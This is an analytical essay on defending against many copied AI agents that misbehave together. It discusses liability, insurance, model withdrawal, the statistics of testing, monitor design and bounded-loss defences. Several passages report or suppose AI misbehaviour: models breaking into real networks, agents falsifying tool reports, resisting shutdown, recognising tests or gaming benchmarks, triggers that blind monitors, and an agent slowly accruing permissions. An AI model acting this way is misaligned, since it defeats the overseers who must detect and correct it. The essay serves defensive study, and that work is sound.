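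Authorities could concentrate on principals in the same way. If 1,500 offending agents belong to three companies, three cases may be enough to deal with all of them, so the relevant N is three. Authorities would need a reliable way to link each agent to its principal, such as the agent identifiers proposed for online markets. Without one, they would have to investigate the 1,500 agents separately.

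Concentration doesn't work on agents that ignore punishment, and it works poorly when the same fault affects thousands of small principals who did nothing obviously wrong. These principals may not know how to prevent the next offence, so larger fines may not help.

### Whom a punishment reaches

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person whose AI assistant offers to speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some of these agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Several of them no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the plan.

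Arbel and colleagues call connecting an agent's acts to a human principal "thin" identification. They think the law needs it but that it won't be enough. The principal may be abroad, dead, bankrupt or impossible to find. Even a careful principal may be unable to predict or watch everything an agent does, since the point of using an agent is to avoid that work.

They would therefore punish agents too, which requires "thick" identification (working out which agents share goals). They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will deter them.

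Copies of an AI agent have the same weights, but that alone doesn't determine whether they share a goal. If a thousand copies are pursuing the same goal, shutting one down does little to set them back. Copies with different tasks may have little interest in each other's success, and then punishing all of them for one copy's act would be like punishing one person for what another did.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued, and a digital certificate would identify its actions. Since almost any goal requires money or computing power, the agents in charge would try to avoid fines and be careful about which other agents they trusted. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money.

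This might work for agents that plan ahead and respond to costs. It would do much less about a fault that makes an agent act against its own goals, or about a trigger that affects a thousand A-corps running on the same model. Those A-corps might all break the law on the same day, even though each is a separate company with its own assets.

A website or market can also take away an agent's access. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much like whitewashing, in which a user sheds a bad reputation by rejoining under a new identity. A ban therefore has to apply to the agent's principal, or to the model if the fault lies there.

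### Deposits and insurance

Money set aside in advance can compensate victims without anyone having to find the offender. The same work on personhood suggests that agents could be required to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. The company providing an agent makes a specific promise, for instance that the agent will email only people on a given list, and puts money into a reserve whose rules it can't secretly change. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim, and an independent verifier checks a record of the agent's actions. If the claim succeeds, the reserve pays the user.

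The agent must not be able to edit the record. Hua and colleagues cite the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents altered what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators reviewed.

Across three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Those figures rose to 79.8% and 7.4% when agents kept clearer records of what users had authorised. The system can check only rules precise enough for a program to apply, so it can enforce "never pay this account" but not "never pay anyone I dislike".

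False positives matter because successful claimants receive money. At a rate of 6.7%, someone who filed a claim after every honest session would win about one claim in fifteen. Claimants must therefore post a bond, which they lose if the claim fails. The bond must be at least about 7% of the payout to make such claims unprofitable.

The reserve itself depends on broken promises being rare. In one example from Hua and colleagues, it holds 1 ether (a cryptocurrency) and pays 0.1 ether per successful claim, so it can cover ten claims. If a trigger makes the agent break its promise to a thousand users, the first ten to file get paid. The other 990 must wait for the provider to add money, and may get nothing if it never does. The provider also loses no more from a thousand broken promises than from ten, so the reserve does not deter the other 990, which account for most of the harm.

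Ordinary insurance relies on customers' losses being largely independent. Suppose 100,000 firms use an agent, and each has a one in a thousand chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, and almost certainly between 70 and 130, so it can charge each firm a little over $1,000 and stay solvent. If one fault causes all the losses, there will usually be no claims, but once in a thousand years, on average, every firm will claim in the same year, and no insurer could pay the $100 billion total.

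### Who should pay

Contracts currently leave much of the risk with customers. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a firm paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, even if an agent destroyed records worth $200,000.

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to shift that risk. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes Lior's proposal for strict liability, under which a principal pays for the harm an agent does even if the principal was careful, as employers often do for employees. Developers and deployers could both count as principals and share the cost. The survey also describes a proposal to build agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses making developers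 pay for defective designs, or hand over profits they made unjustly at other people's expense.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. If an agent exceeds its instructions, that would usually be the company providing it. A website owner who neglected basic security would be responsible for that failure. Providers of high-risk agents might have to post a bond or buy insurance before operating.

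That principle would make the developer liable for faults in a model's weights. Suppose a fault costs each of 100,000 firms $1,000. No firm has lost enough to justify a lawsuit, and none can repair the model or see that 99,999 others have the same problem. The developer can repair it, and would have a strong reason to look for such faults if it expected to pay the full $100 million. Replacing 100,000 small cases with one large case against the developer would also help keep the courts from being swamped.

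But developers don't control everything their models do. The firm using an agent may have given it reckless instructions or far too much access. Reid and colleagues point out that as agents begin to deal with those of other organisations, the available controls move beyond the deployer's reach. Making developers pay for everything might leave deployers with little reason to be careful, but if deployers had to pay instead, there might be nobody with a reason to fix the weights.

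According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive. No legal regime yet divides responsibility for an agent's actions among the model's developer, the suppliers of the surrounding software, the organisation using the agent and the person who approved the action, and no court has ruled on an agent's act as such. Without clear rules, blame may fall on the human reviewer, who was the last to approve the action but may have had little chance of noticing the problem.

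### Withdrawing a model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can remove the same bad disposition from every workplace at once, which no employer can do with people. If the fault lies in the weights, withdrawing the model stops a thousand copies as easily as one, and the authorities need only a single order. The number of offenders then doesn't overwhelm them, provided that someone has identified the faulty model.

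Withdrawing a model mostly harms people who did nothing wrong. If a million copies misbehave in 0.8% of their tasks, withdrawal also ends the 99.2% that were going well, including work that hospitals and banks may depend on. Kleiman's warning about bluffing applies here, because a developer may not believe a regulator that threatens to shut down a model half the economy uses. The threat is more credible if users can switch quickly to another model, preferably one without the same fault.

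The threat of withdrawing a model could also backfire if models themselves respond to it. Arbel and colleagues discuss agents that resist being shut down because they couldn't then complete their goals. If copies of a model share a goal, ending one conversation would barely affect their pursuit of it, but withdrawing the model would stop them all. A punishment severe enough to influence such a model would therefore also give it a strong reason to avoid detection.

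Withdrawal fails if the developer has published the weights. Anyone may have downloaded them, and the developer has no list of who did. The developer can stop offering the original weights and release a repaired version. Websites can stop hosting the original, and companies that rent out computers can forbid customers to run it. None of this deletes a copy on a private machine. Unlike a recalled car, that copy doesn't wear out, so it will work for as long as someone has suitable hardware.

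A recall would still be worth attempting after an accidental fault, since most honest users would probably install the repaired version once they heard about it. The users most likely to keep the faulty version are those who never hear about the recall and those who prefer the version with the fault.

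## How copying also helps the defender

Copying also helps defenders, which counts against the argument's fourth premise, that defenders can't adapt, or copy agents of their own, fast enough. Besides making thorough vetting affordable, copying means that if one released copy misbehaves, the developer learns something about all of them and may be able to repair them all with one update. Defenders can also run as many copies as they can pay for.

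### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of its tasks. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−n × p)

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n.

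After 30,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. But if the released copies carry out ten million tasks a day, a rate close to that limit could still mean nearly 1,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero.

In general, a model that passes n trials and then does N tasks a day could still fail up to 3N/n times a day. Reducing that limit to three failures a day takes as many trials as there are daily tasks, in this case ten million. A large developer could afford that many trials at a dollar each, but a trial that takes an agent several hours costs far more.

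A thousand failures a day may also be tolerable. If they were spread evenly over ten thousand websites, each site would have one bad act every ten days, which even a small team of volunteers could fix.

But the trials must be independent. Suppose the tester ran 100 scenarios 300 times each. If the scenario fully determines the model's behaviour, repeating it adds no information, so the tester has only 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

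### Triggers missing from the tests

The bound applies only to situations like those in the tests. Suppose one real task in 100,000 contains a trigger that always makes the model misbehave. If the tester draws 30,000 tasks at random from real use, there is about a 74% chance that none of them contains it.

More trials would eventually find that trigger, but not one that the tests never include, such as a date next year or a phrase that an attacker makes up after the release. Neither 30,000 trials nor 30 million would reveal such a trigger, and the model could still fail on every task on the day it appeared.

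Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that year in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. One outside partner had built all four exercises, so its mistake put several models in the same misleading situation.

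Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour separately from misalignment that depends on context. Anthropic argues that severe, undiscovered misalignment of the pervasive kind is very unlikely, partly because of its tests. For the context-dependent kind, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it concedes that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The difference makes statistical sense, since repeated testing is good at finding a fault that shows up everywhere but can easily miss one that appears only in a particular situation.

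### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. If it always behaves well in tests it recognises, and recognises 90% of them, only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The bound rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. The tester usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, so doesn't know which bound applies.

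METR (2026) raised this problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, because the model might have known it was being tested. Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Mythos 5 took real people for simulated ones. Developers need different tests for a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested and for one that oversteps because it thinks it is being tested, and they may not know in advance which kind they have.

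Training can make this worse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. She adds that no settled method exists for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

Copying offers a partial remedy because a developer can keep an old model unchanged and examine it again years later with better tests, which is impossible with an employee. According to EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group that looked at results in Anthropic's published model reports, developers who do this tend to find more misconduct than they did at first. They can then estimate how much the earlier tests missed.

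### One offence as evidence about every copy

Monitoring agents during real work avoids some of these problems, because real work includes conditions that no tester thought of. Once one copy has misbehaved, investigators can recreate the situation, run it a few hundred times and estimate how often other copies would do the same. They can then search old records for similar cases.

Anthropic's search of its own records shows how much copies can help a defender, and how a search can fail. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR.

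Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 380 years of full-time work. Employers have not been able to check their staff's past conduct this thoroughly, though Anthropic had to rely on Claude to assess Claude's conduct.

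Finding a fault is also easier than removing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two flaws the company had already described in reports on earlier models. One correction can reach every copy only if somebody knows how to make it, and nobody had yet made a good enough one for these two flaws.

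A bad correction also reaches every copy. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A developer can reduce this danger by updating 1% of copies and waiting before updating the rest, but the other 99% keep the original fault for longer.

### The monoculture debate

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security specialists made a version of this argument when they warned against Microsoft's dominance. More than nine in ten desktop computers ran Windows, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it almost everywhere, and each infected machine could help attack the rest. That January, the Slammer worm had used a flaw in Microsoft's database software to infect about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Geer and his colleagues wanted no operating system to run on more than half of the computers in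 a government or critical industry. The trade association that published their paper represented Microsoft's competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on who published it.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that uniformity helps against some attacks and hurts against others. Many attackers exploit bad settings, such as a default password that nobody changed. Uniformity is a good defence against these attacks because experts can work out one safe configuration and install it everywhere. An office with five different systems will probably set up at least one of them badly.

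Variety helps more against attackers who exploit a flaw in the program. Birman and Schneider pointed out that a company can get variety without buying different programs, because a computer can automatically rearrange where each copy of a program sits in memory. An exploit written for one copy then merely crashes another. Neither uniformity nor variety does much against an attacker who abuses trust, for instance by logging in with a stolen password. Birman and Schneider concluded that a single system with automatic variation is a sensible defence.

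On Geer's view, the danger from AI agents would grow with the market share of the leading model, and governments should limit that share. Whether such a limit would help depends on how many hostile agents a defence can withstand. Suppose each model has an independent 1% chance of turning hostile in a given year. If all agents run on one model, there is a 1% chance that they all turn hostile. If they are split equally between two models, the chance that they all turn hostile falls to one in 10,000, but the chance that at least half do rises to about 2%.

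Using two models instead of one therefore makes a defence a hundred times safer if it can tolerate half its agents being hostile, but only about half as safe if it fails once more than 10% are hostile. Like a mixed panel of checkers, a defence benefits from variety only if it can survive any one model being hostile. With twenty models, each running 5% of the agents, the risk to the defence with the 10% limit would fall to about 0.1%, though twenty good models that fail independently may be hard to find. The average share of bad agents is 1% in every case, so variety only changes how likely the bad agents are to come all at once.

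On Birman and Schneider's view, all copies should have one carefully chosen set of instructions and permissions. That would prevent many careless setup mistakes, such as an instruction never to hand in an incomplete form. The copies would also need automatic variation, but the comparison with operating systems is weaker here. Rearranging memory disrupts an exploit without changing what the program does. A model's faults and skills lie in the same weights, and nobody has a similarly easy way to vary only the faults. Using different prompts made little difference in Nogueira and colleagues' tests.

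Attacks that exploit trust remain a problem for both attackers and defenders. GTG-1002's operators got Claude's help by pretending to be security testers, and using a mixture of models wouldn't have stopped them if every model had believed the story.

So uniformity is probably better than variety against faults that testers can find in advance, but worse against the rest. The case for uniform AI agents therefore depends on how good the tests are.

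### A race between faults and repairs

Testing and repair also have to keep pace with the growth of AI. EleutherAI modelled this race mathematically in 2026. Its model divides the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI into cooperative work, which supports human oversight, and uncooperative work, which makes later systems harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

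Monitoring finds some of the uncooperative work, and developers gradually fix what they find. The share that monitoring covers is:

O = m / (m + e)

Here m is the stock of monitors, audits and repairs, and e is the stock of ways misconduct can escape them. People and cooperative AI add to m. Uncooperative AI adds to e, and so does ordinary growth, because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch even if nothing in them is trying to hide.

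Suppose that, in a simplified round, 95 of every 100 units of AI labour are cooperative and 5 are uncooperative. With leakage of 6%, close to EleutherAI's central estimate, the 95 units accidentally produce 5.7 units of uncooperative work, and the 5 units reproduce themselves. If developers find and fix 28% of the resulting 10.7 uncooperative units, about 7.7 remain, which is still more than the original 5.

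In the full model, the share starts at 5% and settles at around 25% under the central estimate. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, a threshold it admits choosing "somewhat arbitrarily". Under the central estimate, the share passes 10% when AI does about ten times as much of the development work as people do. If AI labour keeps growing at the assumed pace, that would happen roughly 1.4 years after AI and people do equal amounts of the work.

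Developers could keep the share below 10% by investing about three times as much in monitoring, relative to total AI development, or by fixing known problems about six times as fast. Even an extremely high repair rate leaves the share at about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found.

These numbers rest on weak evidence. The calculation assumes that all misconduct reproduces itself in later systems, which EleutherAI concedes isn't true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The calculation also leaves out any change in policy once the problem became obvious, and assumes that repairs never damage cooperative work by mistake. Other assumptions are optimistic, such as constant leakage, which is partly why failure is gradual. A sudden jump in leakage, more like a shared trigger, makes failure abrupt.

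EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different plausible values, and about 35% of the runs ended well. In some runs, observed misconduct was no higher than today's when AI labour equalled human labour. Of those, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the others. A low observed rate is therefore encouraging, but for every good run there was a bad run whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely.

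The fourth premise is therefore plausible but unproven. Defenders fall behind under EleutherAI's central estimate, but tripling monitoring would take an ordinary budget decision rather than a scientific breakthrough.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers' current ability to detect misalignment is easier to judge, because outsiders have examined one company's evidence. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February 2026 and raised it to "low" in August, citing the recent hacking incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

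METR published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

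The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. They assessed the risk of catastrophic harm, so a model could pass their review and still fill an encyclopedia with misleading edits.

They rated the risk low because the models had limited ability, and that reason matters more here than the rating. Limited ability protects people from a thousand bad copies only while it lasts, and models are improving quickly. Being able to run tests millions of times will be of little use unless the tests find misalignment reliably enough to replace that protection.

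### When copying favours defence

Copying is most useful to a defender who finds the fault early. If a fault causes 1,000 bad acts a day and the developer removes it within two days, the total is 2,000. If the fault goes unnoticed for seven months, as it did in Anthropic's January incident, the total is about 210,000. The defender has much less time if a shared trigger makes every one of ten million daily tasks go wrong. More than 400,000 bad acts would then happen in the first hour, so the defender needs a way to pause the agents before anyone understands the fault.

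The defender must also control the weights, as a developer does until it publishes them, or be able to reach whoever controls them. If a wiki's editors notice the fault first, they can change only their own pages. They have to persuade the developer that their few hundred bad edits are part of a larger problem, and the developer may see only a few hundred complaints among millions of satisfied customers.

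Finally, the defender has to be able to trust its own copies. The Hugging Face attack showed that copies don't always report misconduct they see. A developer can test its monitors by planting known offences among ordinary work and counting how many they flag. This is useful, but like other tests, it can miss a monitor that performs well every day until a trigger affects both it and the agents it is watching.

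Suppose a million copies commit 8,000 bad acts on an ordinary day, and a monitor running on the same model catches 99% of them, missing 80. If a trigger then makes every copy commit a bad act and also makes the monitor approve everything, the monitor misses a million. A monitor running on a different model might catch only 90%, missing 800 on an ordinary day, but if the trigger doesn't affect it, it still stops 900,000 of the million. A company could run both and block whatever either one flags. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only about eight bad acts on an ordinary day, but the company would pay for two monitors and block more honest work.

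## Defences that hold however many agents are hostile

Even two good monitors miss some bad acts, so the damage still grows with the number of hostile agents. A defender can stop relying on hostile agents being rare by judging each act rather than the agent behind it, and by limiting the harm that any act can do.

A simple test for such a defence is whether it would keep losses within a limit its owner chose in advance if every other participant were hostile. The limit need not be zero. Star ratings fail this test because hostile accounts would set every score. A two-person rule fails because both approvers would approve the fraud. A shop that never keeps more than $200 in the till passes because a thousand robbers can take no more from the till than one can.

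If at most n harmful acts can take effect before the owner steps in, and each can do at most h of harm, then:

total loss ≤ n × h

The number of hostile agents doesn't appear in this formula, but the owner has to be able to enforce both limits without knowing which agents are hostile.

### Cryptographic access control

Cryptography can block some acts completely. For example, a bank can require a digital signature on every payment instruction. The customer's device signs with a private key, and the bank checks the signature with a matching public key that can't produce signatures. As with encryption, adding attackers who lack the private key makes practically no difference.

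This depends on the mathematics being sound. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws had always been there, but the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which use different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended. Until an organisation moves, it shares the weakness with everyone else who relies on the same mathematics.

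A signature shows only that someone used the key, so if a customer gives her agent the key, the bank will accept whatever the agent signs. Cryptography keeps out anyone without the key, but the owner needs other ways to limit the agents she has given it to.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. A million hostile authors could likewise submit a million false proofs without getting one accepted, though the checker's owner would have to cap the computing time spent on each.

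Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used this principle to build AGORA, a service that verifies compiled programs. Anyone can do the hard work of producing the proofs for a bounty, and users have to trust only the programs that check the results.

Until recently, proofs about real software were too expensive for most projects. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

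In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem showed how much easier it had become to prove security properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. Testing could never cover all of these inputs, because their number has about 154 million digits.

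EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the core of a proof system called Rocq checked the proofs, which cover 239 places where a test passes data into a library. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, far more than people could review, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents. Certain inputs could cause a buffer overflow, which is a common way for attackers to take over a program.

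The work took a few weeks. Even if all fifteen people named on the post had worked on it full time for two months, that would be 2.5 person-years, an eighth of the effort behind seL4. But the seL4 proof establishes much more. It shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*), whereas a library that never crashes could still give the wrong answer every time.

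The October proofs also assume a simplified setting, in which a program does one thing at a time, has all its supporting code built in, and runs on a RISC-V processor with fixed memory. As Anthropic acknowledged, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load the supporting code separately. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a first proof covering a complete run of an ordinary x86 program. One routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in its x86 version and 14 in a RISC-V version. Leip's proof still assumes one particular processor and no interference from outside the program.

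### How harm gets past a valid proof

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do. Suppose the specification for a bank's payment program requires only that no account falls below zero. A hostile programmer could write a program that moves every customer's savings into the programmer's own account, and prove that it meets the specification. The checker would rightly accept the proof, because the bank forgot to require that money leave an account only on its owner's instructions.

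An impossible assumption can make a proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, give an example from a test of AI tools that turn ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The test included the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). One tool's formal version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

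Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose graduate-level statements passed the software's basic checks 89.5% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study, language models judging specifications written by other models missed a quarter of the faults. An agent rewarded in training for finishing proofs may also learn to weaken the statement instead of fixing the bug.

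A specification can be correct but leave out something important. A website that accepts expired passwords may never crash, so proving that it never crashes wouldn't reveal the fault. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs like this, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

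Bugs may also exist in parts of the system that the proof doesn't cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a program that went through 105 million test runs with no memory errors in its own code. The tests still found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one in the supporting software that runs the program. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a critic's account, describes a formally verified library that produced wrong results because of a bug in a component it relied on. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which of its properties they have proved (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026).

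Somebody still has to read the specification. That is far less work than reading the proof, but if every stranger submits a program with its own specification, a project's maintainers will soon have too many specifications to review. The project can avoid this by writing one specification itself and checking every submission against it. Ghanem likewise wants people to keep authority over specifications, because no later check of the code will catch a mistake in the specification.

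### Least privilege

An owner who can't prove that an agent's actions are safe can still limit what the agent can do. Least privilege means giving each agent only the access it needs for its current task. An agent that books a flight might get a payment card that works with one airline, up to $600, until midnight. If the agent is hostile, it can waste $600 on the wrong ticket, but it can't empty the customer's bank account or read her email.

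Bernardi and colleagues recommend restricting the resources that a harmful act requires and the "actuators" used to carry it out. For example, a company can make targeted scam emails harder to send by keeping its employees' names and contact details private.

Developers can easily overlook a form of access, though, as OpenAI did with the software store that its agents used to organise the Hugging Face attack. Some jobs also need broad access. An assistant that handles all of someone's correspondence has to read her messages and send replies in her name, so a hostile one could do a lot of damage without exceeding its permissions.

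### Delays and reversible changes

An owner can also make harmful acts reversible. Suppose a small wiki receives 500 honest edits a day, and a thousand agents make 100,000 bad ones overnight. Volunteers who can undo 1,000 edits a day would need 100 days to undo them all. If the wiki saves a full copy every evening, they can restore the last copy with a single command and lose at most a day's honest edits. The loss would be the same with ten million bad edits. If the agents came back the next night, however, the wiki might have to stop accepting edits for a while.

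Delays help when the owner can't undo an action. A bank could hold large payments for a day and notify the account holder, who can cancel any she didn't intend. Each customer reviews her own payments, so the capacity to review grows with the number of accounts. But the notice has to reach the customer without passing through her agent, because the delay doesn't protect her if the agent reads her messages and can confirm payments for her.

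No one can take back a leaked medical record or a drug that a patient has swallowed, so a delay before releasing a record or giving a drug is valuable. But an ambulance dispatcher can't wait a day to find out whether an instruction was genuine.

### Group limits

Limits on individual agents can fail when there are many copies. One agent that misuses an allowance of $100 a day does little harm, but a million copies with the same allowance can together spend $100 million a day without any of them exceeding its limit. The limit therefore has to apply to the copies' combined spending.

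Suppose the million copies normally spend $2 a day each, or $2 million in total. A group limit of $3 million a day leaves room for busy days and reduces the worst possible daily loss by 97%. To enforce it, a payment service could keep a single balance for all the copies, subtract each purchase before approving it, and refuse any purchase that would take the balance below zero. The check and the subtraction have to happen in one step, or two copies could both see the last $100 and spend it.

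A shared balance lets hostile copies harm honest customers by using it up. Thirty thousand copies spending $100 each would exhaust the $3 million, and the other 970,000 couldn't buy anything until the next day. Lowering the individual limit to $10 would raise the number of hostile copies needed to 300,000.

How the owner defines the group also matters. Suppose the million copies belong to 100,000 principals, each with ten copies and a limit of $1,000 a day. This limit works well against one dishonest principal, who can't get around it by starting more copies. But if a shared trigger affects the whole model, 100,000 principals can still lose $1,000 each, which is $100 million again. Only a limit across all copies of the model would reduce that total.

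Enforcing both kinds of limit requires knowing which agents share a principal and which share a model. Agent identifiers can show which share a principal, as long as one principal can't register under many identities. Finding out which share a model is harder, because an agent may not reveal its model, and a developer that has published the weights can't count the copies. A single shop can't detect the total either, because if the copies spread their $100 million over 10,000 shops, each receives $10,000, which may look like an ordinary day's trade. The limit therefore has to apply where the payments come together, for example at a card network or at the company that runs the model.

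A shop can avoid having to identify its customers by limiting how much they can buy in total, for example to $20,000 of gift cards a day. This limit holds even if every customer is hostile and lies about who they are, but the shop has to turn away honest customers once it has sold the day's cards.

### Acts that are hard to check

These methods work best when it is easy to tell whether an act is harmful, or at least to put a limit on the harm. Reid and colleagues note that agents do well at programming partly because errors show up quickly. Legal work is harder to check because it takes a qualified lawyer. Long-range plans are even harder to check, because there is no correct answer to compare them with and early mistakes compound.

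Advice presents a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 clinics each ask a copy of the same model which of two scanners to buy. If the scanners are equally good and the copies have no bias, each scanner should get about 500 recommendations, with a standard deviation of about 16. If one got 580, something would almost certainly be wrong. But real scanners differ in price and quality, so 580 may be the right number. Each clinic also sees only its own recommendation, which may be reasonable. A supplier who had secretly influenced the model could gain many sales without any clinic being able to prove its advice was bad.

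Persuasion is also hard to limit, since a popular assistant has good reasons to talk to millions of people and each message may be harmless by itself. A research agent can do harm by repeatedly choosing less promising experiments, and nobody sees the results of those it passed over.

Influence can also build up slowly enough to stay within any daily limit. An agent might ask for one more permission each month, always with a good reason, and have 36 after three years. Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils in a similar way. Organisations can make all permissions expire every year, so someone has to review the whole set before renewing it. But that person still has to judge whether an agent with a good record deserves so much power.

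Owners have to trust the agent to some extent for work like this. They can vet the model, compare its advice with advice from different models, and leave the final decision to a person, but these measures all still depend on faults being rare or independent. An owner can reduce that dependence by using unchecked advice mainly for decisions that are easy to reverse. For example, a clinic could rent the scanner for three months before buying it.

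### What these defences cost

Delays add up when work has many steps. If each of twenty steps must wait a day for possible objections, a job that agents could finish in an afternoon takes nearly three weeks. A company that accepts such delays may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, at least until the competitor suffers an attack.

Group limits concentrate power in whoever enforces them. An organisation that enforces a spending limit across all copies of a model can see what all of its users buy, and could stop a million people's agents at once. The all-hostile test doesn't cover this danger because in that test the owner is assumed to be honest, so a system can pass it without protecting anyone from the owner.

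Strangers also get fewer chances to prove themselves. If curl had given newcomers almost no access, it might never have discovered some of its most active contributors. Requiring a proof with every contribution would be fairer in one respect, because a contributor's reputation wouldn't affect the check. But it would exclude people who can't write proofs or pay for an AI that can, and people whose work, such as designing user interfaces, has no precise specification. Keles compares databases to a car's engine and user interfaces to its seats, which have general design guidelines but no formula.

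Verified software is also of little use if nobody installs it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk investment, with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified versions.

### Keeping systems open

Some openness is worth keeping even though it leads to losses. Suppose a public library lends 50,000 books a year and never gets 1,000 of them back. At $20 a book, it loses $20,000. If guards and deposits would cost $60,000 and put off poorer readers, the library should accept the losses. This reasoning depends on losses staying near 1,000 books a year, and copied agents undermine that kind of assumption. A limit on how many books can be out at once would cap what the library could lose, without guards or deposits.

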